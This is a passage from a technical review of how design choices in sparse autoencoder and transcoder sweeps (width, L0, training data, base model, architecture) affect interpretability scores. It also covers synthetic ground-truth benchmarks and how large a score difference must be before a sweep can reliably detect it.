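The first term shrinks as the dictionary's width n grows. The second does not depend on n, so it is the error that would remain at unlimited width. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, the terms are 0.276 and 0.199, and the total error is 0.474. Doubling the width lowers the total by 6%, to 0.445, while doubling k instead lowers it by 9%, to 0.431. The negative coefficient on the interaction term ln k ln n means that extra width helps more when more latents are active.

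The fit applies only while k is far below the number of entries in the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number. Gao and colleagues also caution that comparing errors across widths is not quite fair. A wider dictionary has more combinations of k latents, so it can fit an activation more closely even if its features are no better.

### Sparsity

The best L0 depends on the metric. In SAEBench, scores for loss recovered, RAVEL, TPP and absorption improved as L0 rose. Automated interpretability scores were often better at a low L0, and sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes best at intermediate values.

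A higher L0 can improve reconstruction substantially. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), raising the sparsity penalty on a Pythia-160M dictionary with 8,192 latents cut L0 from about 160 to 23 and explained variance from 0.75 to 0.53. A higher L0 also reduces the pressure to absorb or combine features to keep fewer latents active. Karvonen and colleagues think this may be why TPP and RAVEL scores were unexpectedly best at an L0 above 400.

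Interpretability scores may be higher at low L0 because each latent is active less often. The average latent is active on a fraction L0 / width of tokens. In a dictionary of 65,000 latents, that is one token in 1,000 at an L0 of 65 and one in 100 at an L0 of 650. Latents that are active more often tend to respond to more kinds of text, so a single short description fits them less well. This is also consistent with the rise in interpretability with width, because at the same L0, latents in a wider dictionary are active less often on average.

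Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. They chose this range by judgement rather than by maximizing a combined score, because any weighting of the eight scores would be arbitrary. Someone might reasonably choose a lower L0 to read individual latents, or a higher one to edit facts. Gao and colleagues had found a similar conflict on GPT-2 small. As k rose, explanations based on token patterns got worse, while probe scores first improved and then declined.

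A newer sweep found less conflict between reconstruction and interpretability. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. On selected layers, they combined widths from 16k to 1M with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. For the 1B model, increasing either L0 or width improved reconstruction without significantly affecting automated interpretability scores.

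Two differences from SAEBench might account for this. The L0 range was much narrower, and the training loss penalised latents that were active too often, so none was active on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues found that frequently active latents were slightly less interpretable, so this penalty may have removed the latents that would have lowered the scores at high L0. They trained extra seeds for only one combination of width and L0 in each group of models, so their results don't show how much chance affects the rest of the grid.

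### Training length and choice of data

Karvonen and colleagues scored checkpoints of their 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs after 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, and improved slowly afterwards. They warn that a small gain in score can mean a large difference in quality and that wider dictionaries may need longer training. A checkpoint at 50 million tokens also differs from an SAE trained for only 50 million, because it is taken long before the learning rate starts falling to zero in the last fifth of the run. That decay usually reduces the error.

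In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They followed SAEBench's set-up for four architectures, using Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B as base models. SAEs trained on much less data reconstructed activations almost as well. For a 16k ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B with the lightest penalty, loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million activations and 0.995 with 500 million.

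That gap looks negligible partly because the zeroed baseline inflates the score. The SAE from the smaller run failed to recover 0.7% of the loss, about 40% more than the 0.5% in the larger run. The accuracy of one-latent probes also rose with more data, from 0.756 to 0.805. But Ghosh and colleagues fixed the penalty weight, and L0 fell from about 1,400 to 1,290 as the data grew, so some of the change in either score may come from the change in sparsity.

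Other scores did not rise steadily with data. Absorption was often better in the SAEs trained on less data, while automated interpretability, SCR and RAVEL moved up and down, and unlearning varied most. Chance may explain much of this variation, since the direction of the change differed between configurations. Dictionaries with similar scores could still contain different latents. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents after 5 million activations closely matched a latent in the dictionary trained on 500 million, rising to 29% after 50 million.

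The choice of activations mattered as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already picked. Farthest-point sampling gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons but worse reconstruction. It tends to select unusual activations. At the smallest budget on Gemma-2-2B, the selected vectors were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream. An SAE that uses them is trained on relatively little of the ordinary text on which researchers measure its reconstruction.

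Useful training length probably depends on width too. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models the joint effect of dictionary width and activation diversity. The law holds sparsity fixed, and the paper's comparison with JumpReLU tests only whether the benefit of more data levels off, so it does not rank architectures at equal L0.

### The base model

Reconstruction trends were consistent between Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, but the patterns for SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differed substantially. For example, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M.

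Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's limited abilities. These four scores depend on how well the model represents spelling, professions or demographic traits, and a small model may not represent them well. For example, a dictionary cannot isolate a direction for gender if the model has no clear one. The explanation is plausible, but two base models cannot confirm it because they differ in training data and design as well as size. The SAEs also came from different depths, layer 12 of 26 in one model and layer 8 of 12 in the other, and layer alone can change the scores a great deal. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, sparse-probing scores rose at later layers, and unlearning scores were close to zero at the last layer tested, regardless of width.

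Some scores depend more than others on what the base model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained 16k TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The SAEs for the random model scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues advise against comparing TPP across models because it measures changes in probe accuracy, and probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

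The base model also affects how wide a dictionary needs to be. Within the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues found that a larger model needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error at k = 32. A width that works for a small research model may therefore be too small for a large one.

### Do the same choices matter in transcoders?

Transcoders are dictionaries that predict the output of part of a network from its input. They usually replace the MLP, the block in each layer that processes every token separately. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer helps predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use these tools to trace circuits, the chains of latents through which a model arrives at a prediction.

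Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared four ways of enforcing sparsity in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, with 32,768 latents in each of the model's 36 layers. Ordinary TopK keeps ten latents active per token in each layer. Their own version has a single budget of 360, filled by the strongest latents from any layer. The BatchTopK version shares this budget across tokens as well.

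| Method | L0 across all layers | Unexplained variance | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 |

As in SAEBench, TopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU, here by a wide margin. Earlier work had found JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives, which was partly why McDougall and colleagues chose it for their own dictionaries. The training recipe may explain some of this disagreement. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, 41% of JumpReLU latents were dead, meaning they had stopped activating, compared with about 3% for the TopK methods. A recipe that kept more JumpReLU latents active might have narrowed the gap.

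The BatchTopK result also depends on the switch to fixed thresholds after training. During training, BatchTopK had the lowest unexplained variance of all, at 27.0%. With the fixed thresholds, the number of active latents fell from 360 to 289 and the error rose. Zhuo and colleagues found that this happened because the estimated thresholds were too high.

Sharing the budget across layers helped because some layers are harder to reconstruct. When each layer had ten latents, unexplained variance was above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last layer. The shared budget gave 12 to 14 latents to most of the middle layers and about one to the last. Reconstruction improved in 27 of the 36 layers and worsened in the final nine.

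The transcoder results on width and sparsity broadly agree with the earlier scaling law. Doubling the width lowered unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents (L0) lowered it by about 9%. Because TopK fixes L0 exactly, Zhuo and colleagues could vary width and L0 independently. An earlier JumpReLU sweep of cross-layer transcoders could not separate the two effects because L0 shifted whenever the width changed.

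McDougall and colleagues also tested a skip connection, which ordinary SAEs do not have. It adds a learned linear function of the input directly to the predicted output. The connection improved reconstruction at a given L0 in both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. It introduces extra parameters, and it also means the latents do not have to reproduce the part of the MLP that behaves linearly.

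Better reconstruction did not always come with better circuits. The replacement score in the table is the share of influence on the model's prediction that travels from the input tokens through latents, without passing through the transcoder's errors. JumpReLU had the second-best replacement score despite having the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active latents, which give the influence more paths to follow. Their own method beat JumpReLU with fewer active latents, so sparsity cannot explain that lead. But JumpReLU differs from the other two methods in both architecture and sparsity, so comparing it with them does not separate the two effects.

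## What do sweeps show when the true features are known?

Because a language model's true features are unknown, researchers build artificial activations from directions they choose themselves. They train SAEs on these activations and check how many of the chosen directions the SAEs find. A sweep on such data measures recovery directly, but its findings apply to language models only as far as the artificial data resemble real activations.

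### Building activations from known directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, designed a standard artificial world of this kind. It has 16,384 true features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A program makes each activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features. A feature becomes active if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on how common the feature should be.
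2. Give each active feature a random strength, on average between 4 and 5.
3. Apply the hierarchy. A child feature stays active only if its parent is active, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. If several children of one parent are active, keep one at random.
4. Multiply each active direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant vector.

The third step arranges most features in a hierarchy, much as a dog is always an animal and never a bird. The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. Target rates range from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and on average 34 features are active at once.

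So many directions cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. Cosine similarity measures their overlap, with 1 meaning that two directions are the same and 0 that they are perpendicular. Here the average feature has a similarity of about 0.15, ignoring sign, with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

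### Two scores for recovery

The ground-truth mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the dictionary contains the right directions. An algorithm pairs latents with true features, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average over the m pairs:

MCC = (1/m) Σ |cos(latent direction, true direction)|

Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the latents are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The second latent is closer to the first feature, but the first latent already matches that feature exactly. The best one-to-one pairing has similarities of 1 and 0.6, so the MCC is their mean, 0.8. Without the one-to-one rule, a dictionary could score well by finding the same feature many times.

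The ground-truth F1 measures whether latents are active when their features are. It compares each latent with the true feature closest to it in direction. Precision P is the share of the latent's active samples in which the feature is also active, and recall R is the share of the feature's active samples in which the latent is also active. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), averaged over latents. A latent that has exactly the right direction and is active whenever its feature is, but twice as often as the feature, still contributes a perfect score to the MCC, while its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.

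### Better recovery with worse reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features, because they expect SAEs trained on real models to have too few latents as well. A controller adjusted the sparsity penalty of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs during training until they reached the intended L0, which avoids the imprecise matching that weakens many comparisons on language models. Each SAE took 15 to 20 minutes to train, so it was practical to repeat runs. For most architectures, the spread between seeds was too small to see on a plot.

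Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were similar on all three measures. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time, taking the direction that best fits the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the search on what is left.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. The true features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better but their MCC and F1 fell, while the other architectures reconstructed worse. When many features share few dimensions, some direction always lies close to the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, so a careful search can reduce the error with latents unrelated to the features present.

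The best Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain information that a simple classifier can read but the SAEs don't fully extract.

The Matryoshka result fits the explanation for its low absorption on language models, which is that its early latents have to represent general features. But this world may suit the design unusually well, because the first three nested groups had 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, matching the numbers of features in the top three levels of the hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead with a deeper hierarchy and with weaker or stronger correlations, but ReLU SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely.

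### A simpler world with a different winner

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. The features were active independently of each other, with no hierarchy, and an average of 20 were active at once. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values. They measured recovery by each true feature's similarity to its closest latent.

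When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. When some features were active in one sample in 16 and others in one in 300,000, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

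Part of this gap between reconstruction and recovery arises because some features are active much more often than others. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. TopK's score of 43% therefore looks poor only because it counts rare features as much as common ones.

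Differences in feature frequency cannot explain the equal-frequency result, but the small number of dimensions can. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with it, so it can reproduce about 12% of the activation's squared length. If a search picked 20 such directions one at a time, fitting each to what the previous ones had left over, less than a tenth of the squared length would remain (0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.08). A dictionary of random directions could therefore reconstruct this data well without containing a single true feature. SAE encoders select latents less effectively than such a search, but a reconstruction score of 67% is still clearly weak evidence that the SAE recovered the true features here.

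### Why the two studies rank architectures differently

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so the studies do not contradict each other about which SAE is best. But they do conflict over Matryoshka SAEs, which were best in one study and no better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU in the other. An obvious explanation is that the other study's world had no general features to learn, so the early groups of a Matryoshka SAE could reduce their error only by blending unrelated features, and nesting brought no benefit.

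That explanation is incomplete, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. In this table, recovery is the mean similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 20 | Recovery, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 100 | Recovery, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
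| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last in the same world where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found them best. The remaining differences are in training and scoring. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned the JumpReLU settings for synthetic data and added a loss designed to revive dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs, which improved those SAEs' scores, especially at low L0. An L0 of 20 is near the low end of their range, where dead latents hurt Matryoshka SAEs most, and 100 is far above that range. The recovery measure in the table also lacks the one-to-one rule. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which reverses the ranking.

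It is also unclear why TopK leads. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a fixed limit on every activation leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. They also call the lead an artifact of simplified data, because on Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with random, frozen parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. But TopK also led on SynthSAEBench, which includes both hierarchy and correlation. And scores on Gemma cannot measure how many true features an SAE has found.

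A ranking from one synthetic study is therefore specific to the training recipes and synthetic data used. There is stronger evidence that how well a tool reconstructs its input can differ from how well it recovers the true features, since both studies found this with different data, code and measures.

### How too low an L0 merges features

Researchers can set L0 to the true number of active features in synthetic data, but they have to guess that number for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied the effects of a wrong guess in *Sparse but Wrong*.

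Their simplest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with strength 1. In 40% of samples only the first is active, in 40% both are, and in 20% neither is. The average number of active features is 1.2, but the SAE can use only one latent per sample.

If the latents are exactly the two features, the SAE makes no error when the first feature is alone. When both are active, it misses one of them, a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the first latent is instead tilted toward the second feature, to (0.83, 0.55), the error rises to 0.31 when the first feature is alone but falls to 0.08 when both are active. The average is then 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15. Training minimises the error, so it favours the merged latent.

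The example keeps the second latent at (0, 1). If that latent moves to (0.71, 0.71) and the first stays at (1, 0), the error disappears. The dictionary then has one latent for the first feature and another for the two features together, like a "red triangle" latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for a simplified SAE with perpendicular features. If some samples have more active features than the SAE is allowed active latents, a small tilt away from the correct dictionary always lowers the average error, so training would move away from the correct solution even if it started there.

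They confirmed this with five features and a true L0 of 2. An SAE that started from the correct dictionary, but with an L0 of 1.8, drifted away from it. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up a component of it with the same sign as the correlation. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. Uncorrelated features did not mix at all, although the proof implies a positive tilt whenever two features compete for one latent. The proof leaves out the constants that real SAEs add in the encoder and decoder, which may explain the difference.

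In a larger world with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two at equal sparsity would reject the correct dictionary. The usual plots of reconstruction against L0 are therefore an unreliable way to compare dictionaries, at least where L0 is below the true value.

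Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct. Setting it too low damaged all of them, and the damage was hard to undo. When L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 during training, many latents remained wrong, even though an SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the right features.

### Looking for a suitable L0 in a real model

If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore trained SAEs at a range of L0 values and calculated the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents in each dictionary. In the world with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

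They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy across more than 100 sparse-probing tasks also peaked near 200, above the compromise of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues suggested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked up the reported L0 of common open-source SAEs and found that most were below 100.

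The method is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. On one Gemma layer, the curve was almost flat across a wide range of L0 values above 200, and its lowest point was in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the method alongside other tests. Its agreement with probing is encouraging, but probing accuracy is also a proxy, so neither measure establishes how many features are truly active.

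There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents appeared to become purer while others became more mixed. The best L0 also depends on width. When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, the similarity was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. An L0 chosen for one dictionary therefore needs to be checked again at another width.

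### Different targets, different best L0

On SynthSAEBench, the best sparsity level depends on whether SAEs are scored by MCC or F1. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark, one for each combination of five architectures and seven L0 values from 15 to 45. MCC rose slowly with L0 or levelled off. F1 fell steadily for four of the architectures, and for Matryoshka SAEs it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. A researcher choosing a BatchTopK SAE by F1 would pick an L0 of 15, the lowest tested, but one choosing by MCC would have no reason to go that low.

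As L0 rises, latents detect more occurrences of their features but also produce more false alarms. The scores diverge because false alarms lower F1 but not MCC, which depends only on the latents' directions. MCC is the more relevant score for steering a model along a latent's direction, and F1 for detecting a concept. The argument in *Sparse but Wrong* is mainly about directions, so its "correct" L0 may not be the best one for detection.

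### What if real activations are not sums of sparse directions?

In all these worlds, an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions. Some real features may not be fixed directions. For example, researchers have found concepts that language models arrange in a circle. A dictionary could cover a circle with several latents spaced around it, but no single latent would be the right answer, and there would be no true direction to compare it with when computing MCC.

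Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that synthetic data are a best case. SAEs assume sparse directions, so a design that fails when this assumption holds is unlikely to work when it doesn't. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but it does not establish their further claim that the difficulty lies in the SAEs and not in the assumption, because real dictionaries could have both problems.

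A synthetic world can also be harder than a real model if its features are more crowded. Korznikov and colleagues say that more realistic data would only make recovery more difficult, because their features are independent. But their world has only 100 dimensions, far fewer than real models have, and random directions in it have an average similarity of about 0.36 to their closest neighbour, against 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. An architecture that fails in such a small space might do better in a larger one.

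The best evidence that SynthSAEBench resembles language models is that it reproduces several patterns seen in them. For example, Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents but reconstruct poorly, and supervised probes outperform SAEs. Researchers already knew these patterns, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than correctly predicting a new one would be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They recommend using synthetic data to find and diagnose promising designs, then testing those designs on language models.

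## How large must a difference be before a sweep can detect it?

Most sweeps on language models have only one training run per setting, so a difference between two scores may be due to chance. Three sources of chance matter most:

- The evaluation seed determines which examples and latents a benchmark samples when it scores a finished dictionary.
- The training seed changes the dictionary that a given design produces.
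- The checkpoint is the point in training at which researchers score the dictionary, and scores can rise or fall from one checkpoint to the next.

Researchers can attribute a difference to a design choice only if the difference is large compared with all three. Even a highly repeatable score can measure something other than quality.

### Scoring one dictionary five times

Chanin isolated the effect of the evaluation seed by running each SAEBench evaluation five times with different seeds on the same dictionary, a Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Any spread in the scores is therefore reseed noise. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their mean.

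| Score | Mean | Standard deviation, s | CV | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
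| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The CV can mislead when a score is close to zero. TPP has the same standard deviation with 10 latents as with 500, but its CV is 14 times larger with 10 because the mean is much smaller. To compare two dictionaries, researchers need the standard deviation itself.

With one latent, the standard deviation was 0.009 for the original sparse-probing score and 0.001 for sae-probes. Chanin attributes the smaller deviation to the larger number of datasets (113 instead of five) and the use of cross-validation to choose the penalty on each probe's weights. Karvonen and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues found their probe score noisy even with 61 datasets, so more datasets may not be enough on their own.

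RAVEL's overall score is stable for a different reason. It is the average of two scores, cause and isolation, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the average had a standard deviation of only 0.001. A seed that raises one score must therefore lower the other by about as much. Reporting only the cause score gives a much noisier result than reporting the average.

Automated interpretability has two random steps, the choice of 1,000 latents and the language model's judgements. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, which suggests that the choice of latents causes most of the noise. But on a smaller Gemma Scope dictionary, the standard deviation was 0.003 whether or not the latents stayed the same.

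Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench metric to be deterministic, so that two laboratories get the same score for the same SAE. Fixing the seed achieves this but hides the noise without removing it, since a different seed would have given a different score and perhaps changed the ranking.

### The smallest reliable difference

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If each score has a standard deviation of σ and the errors are independent, the difference has a variance of σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. For two equally good SAEs, 95% of differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ.

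Chanin did not know σ and had only the estimate s from five evaluations, which may well be too low. The t distribution allows for this. With five evaluations it has four degrees of freedom, and 2.776 replaces 1.96:

smallest reliable difference = t × s × √2 = 2.776 × s × 1.414 ≈ 3.93 s

For SCR with 500 latents, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.022 = 0.086, about a quarter of the score. For sae-probes with five latents, it is 3.93 × 0.002 = 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 is not good evidence that one SAE is better. For TPP with 10 latents, the threshold is larger than the score, so even an SAE that scored zero could not be reliably identified as worse than this one.

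Some published differences are easily large enough to detect. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs led on SCR by 30 to 40%, measured with 20 latents. On Chanin's dictionary, that score had a mean of 0.263 and a standard deviation of 0.008. A 30% lead over that mean would be about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.031, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain it.

These thresholds may not apply to other dictionaries. Chanin repeated the test on the smaller Gemma Scope dictionary and on one dictionary each for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and writes that s varies by up to about a factor of two. But for SCR with 500 latents, s ranges in the paper's tables from 0.007 on Llama to 0.060 on GPT-2 small, which gives thresholds of about 0.03 and 0.24. Researchers who need a precise threshold should therefore estimate s on their own SAE, as Chanin recommends.

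The threshold limits false alarms to 5%, but it does not prevent misses. If the true difference is exactly as large as the threshold, random errors push the measured difference below it about half the time. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues estimated both kinds of error by simulation, using noise measured on five machine-learning tasks. They compared two methods by one run each and declared a winner if the gap was at least as large as a typical published improvement. This gave about 10% false alarms and missed about 75% of the real improvements they considered large enough to matter.

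### Averaging several evaluations

If a researcher averages S evaluations of each SAE, the variance of each average is σ²/S. The threshold becomes

t × s × √(2/S)

where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom, because both sets of evaluations contribute to the estimate of s. For three seeds, t is 2.776 and the threshold is about 2.27 s. For five seeds, t is 2.306 and the threshold is about 1.46 s. On SCR with 500 latents, these are differences of 0.050 and 0.032, compared with 0.086 for single evaluations.

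Chanin's paper gives this formula but prints multipliers that are too low, roughly 1.6 s for three seeds and 1.0 s for five. A researcher who used them would declare a difference between equally good SAEs about 12% of the time with three seeds and 15% with five, instead of 5%.

Averaging helps only if the threshold shrinks as the number of runs grows. Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated averages of 50 runs but kept the same threshold. False alarms fell below 5%, but the comparison missed about 90% of the improvements that mattered.

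One proposal is to measure how often method A beats method B in paired runs. A counts as better if this share is reliably above 50% and could plausibly be above 75%. In simulations, this rule gave about 5% false alarms and missed about 30% of the improvements that mattered.

### Noise from the training seed and the checkpoint

Evaluating one SAE many times gives a precise score for that SAE, but not for its design. Training the same design from another seed would give a different SAE with a different score. Measuring this variation directly requires training again, which takes a lot of compute.

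The final checkpoints of a single training run might be enough to estimate how much scores vary between runs. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 language models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their initial weights and ten only in the order of their data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the final checkpoints of one run also varied more between initial weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). They therefore measure noise by the spread of scores over the final checkpoints, which requires no additional training.

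Comparing unfinished runs is also risky because a ranking can change systematically late in training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the loss curves of two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a language model's weights, could cross several times while the learning rate was falling. Averaging checkpoints from before that phase would give a stable but possibly wrong ranking.

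### Four similar dictionaries, three training seeds each

Chanin's panel of Matryoshka SAEs lets us compare these sources of noise with a real design choice. The four variants draw one, two, three or four random sizes for their nested groups at every training step. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds on 300 million tokens. Without the earliest checkpoints, each of the 12 runs has nine scored checkpoints, which gives 108 values for each score.

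The variance decomposition splits the variation in each score into three parts:

1. Average all the values for each variant. The variance of these four averages is the variant part, which is the signal.
2. Within each variant, average the checkpoints of each seed and take the variance of the three seed averages. The mean of these variances over the four variants is the training-seed part.
3. Within each run, take the variance over checkpoints. The mean over all 12 runs is the checkpoint part.

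Each part divided by the sum of all three is its share. Here is an invented example with two variants, two seeds and two checkpoints:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Variant average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Variant B | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.79 | 0.76 |

The variant averages lie 0.015 from their overall mean, the seed averages 0.02 from their variant's mean, and the checkpoints 0.01 from their run's mean. Squaring these distances gives variances of 0.000225, 0.0004 and 0.0001, so variants account for 31% of the total variance, seeds for 55% and checkpoints for 14%. B is better than A by 0.03 on average, but a researcher who trained A only from seed 2 and B only from seed 1 would find A slightly ahead.

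The variant share is above zero even when the variants are identical, because the averages of noisy values never match exactly. To see how large it gets by chance, Chanin simulated 5,000 panels of the same size from pure noise. The share exceeded 0.05 in about 21% of them, 0.10 in about 2%, and 0.20 in less than 0.1%. Chanin treats a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a score separates the variants.

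Only seven of the 34 scores passed. Four were basic SAEBench measurements: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the fraction of latents that are alive. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. The first three basic measurements are closely related measures of reconstruction, so the seven passes are not independent.

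| Score | Variant share | Training-seed share | Checkpoint share | Different winners over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 2 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 2 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 2 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 3 |
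| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 3 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1 |
| TPP, 100 latents | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 3 |

The simulation treats all 108 values as independent, which makes the 0.20 threshold too lenient for scores that depend strongly on the training seed. The nine checkpoints from each run share a seed, so each variant has only three independent runs. If training seeds were the only source of noise, the variant share would average about a quarter even for identical variants.

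A stricter test compares the variant share with a third of the seed share, which is roughly what seed noise alone would produce in averages of three runs. For sae-probes with one latent, the variant share is about ten times that threshold, so the difference is convincing. For RAVEL it is 2.9 times the threshold, and chance produces a ratio that high about one time in ten, so RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful.

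The threshold is too strict for other scores. As Chanin points out, the checkpoint part includes any steady rise or fall during training, which lowers the variant share. TPP with 500 latents fell steadily during training, and its variant share is only 0.05. Yet the same variant won in all three seeds, and the four variants ranked nearly the same in each.

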